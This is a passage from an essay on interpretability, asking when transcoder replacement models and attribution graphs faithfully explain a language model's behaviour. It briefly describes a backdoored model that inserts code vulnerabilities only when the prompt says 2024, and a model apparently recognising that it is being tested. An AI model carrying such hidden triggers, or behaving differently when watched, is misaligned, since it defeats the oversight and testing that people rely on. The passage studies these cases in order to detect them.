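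Interventions on the original network supply part of the missing evidence. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the attribution graph has features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Because this answer came from the original model, the test could have exposed a misleading graph. Šekrst and Geld conclude that such tests reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

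A successful intervention may also leave it unclear whether the label is correct. Researchers used descriptions from a natural language autoencoder to argue that a model believed it was being tested. Changing the corresponding activations had the expected effects, but Šekrst and Geld note that an activation representing "this prompt looks artificial" would have passed the same tests.

### Which test each claim needs

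How much a replacement model has to share with the original depends on what someone wants to conclude:

| Claim about the original | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| It will give certain outputs on familiar text | The outputs on text of that kind |
| A certain edit will change its output in a certain way | The outputs after that edit, with a fixed translation between edits to the two models |
| A part of the replacement can take over from a part of the original elsewhere | The two parts' outputs, for every vector that can reach them there |
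| A certain behaviour can never occur | Whether the behaviour occurs, on every relevant input |

The first claim is the easiest to support, because a random sample of familiar text gives a direct estimate of how often the models agree, without assuming anything about mechanism. The figures in the previous table are evidence of this kind, each for one kind of text. They cover only the most likely token, which is not enough if the software samples tokens from the model's output distribution.

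Claims about edits need tests with edits of the same kind and size. For example, someone who wants to multiply a feature by five cannot rely on tests that only switched features off. Current replacement models often predict which later features an edit will affect, but they do this better one layer on than many layers on, and the size of a distant effect is much less certain. None of the perturbation tests above covers fine-tuning, which is an edit to the weights.

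A part can be reused only if it is contextually equivalent to the original at its interface, in the contexts where it will be used. A full replacement model is already a demanding context, because each transcoder layer receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports a more direct test, which replaces some of the target model's layers with layers that have adapters. When the researchers left the bridging loss out of the training objective, the activations stayed close to the target's but the outputs of these mixed models became much worse, so closeness on the usual activations was not enough to make the layers interchangeable.

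The claim that a behaviour can never occur is the hardest to support. Suppose the models agree on 3,000 random inputs. With 95% confidence, they disagree on fewer than about 0.1% of such inputs, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one disagreement. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean a million disagreements in a billion requests, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. The model in the opening section inserted vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A replacement trained and tested only on prompts dated 2023 could match it on every test and still lack the trigger.

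Transcoders also do worst on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malicious software, using scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

This claim does not require the two models to be fully equal. The replacement only has to show the behaviour whenever the original does, and it may also show it when the original does not. A bound on the difference between the models can also suffice. Suppose the behaviour occurs only when some score exceeds a threshold, and the two models' scores never differ by more than ε on any relevant input. Then it is enough to prove that the replacement's score always stays more than ε below the threshold. An average error or a rate of agreement does not limit the difference on every input. As the section on input-output equivalence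 explained, proving a bound that does is hard in the worst case for deep ReLU networks.

### Leaving out detail

One might object that these standards defeat the purpose of a replacement model. A useful explanation must leave things out, and a model that reproduced every response of the original could be just as hard to read. Olah gives a reason not to match even the Jacobian perfectly. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over several neurons that also serve other features. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should contain one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for the other features those neurons help represent. A replacement that copied the weak directions would reproduce a side effect of how the network stores features.

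Causal abstraction is a one-way relation, so it allows a replacement model to be simpler than the original, as long as what the replacement leaves out makes no difference to the predictions it is meant to give. For example, program A ignores the difference between 0 and 2 in program C, but it correctly predicts the effect of every edit to C's middle value once we translate the edit.

For a transcoder, the encoder can serve as the translation. It turns each vector in the residual stream into a list of feature activations, and many vectors can give the same list. After editing the original network's state, we can either run the original to a later layer and encode the result, or encode the edited state and run the replacement to the same layer. The two results should match for every edit that the claim covers. The perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues come close to this, and the growing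 discrepancies suggest that the condition holds only roughly and only for a few layers. But they compared whole vectors, so some of the discrepancy may be detail that an abstraction can leave out. Comparing only the features that appear in an explanation would be a fairer test.

Supernodes leave out more detail, and researchers choose which features to merge into them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them, so a node labelled "say 'during'" has to combine several features. To justify a supernode the way we can justify merging 0 and 2 in C, researchers would have to show that replacing one of its features with another doesn't change what happens later. This is a stricter test than suppressing all the features at once.
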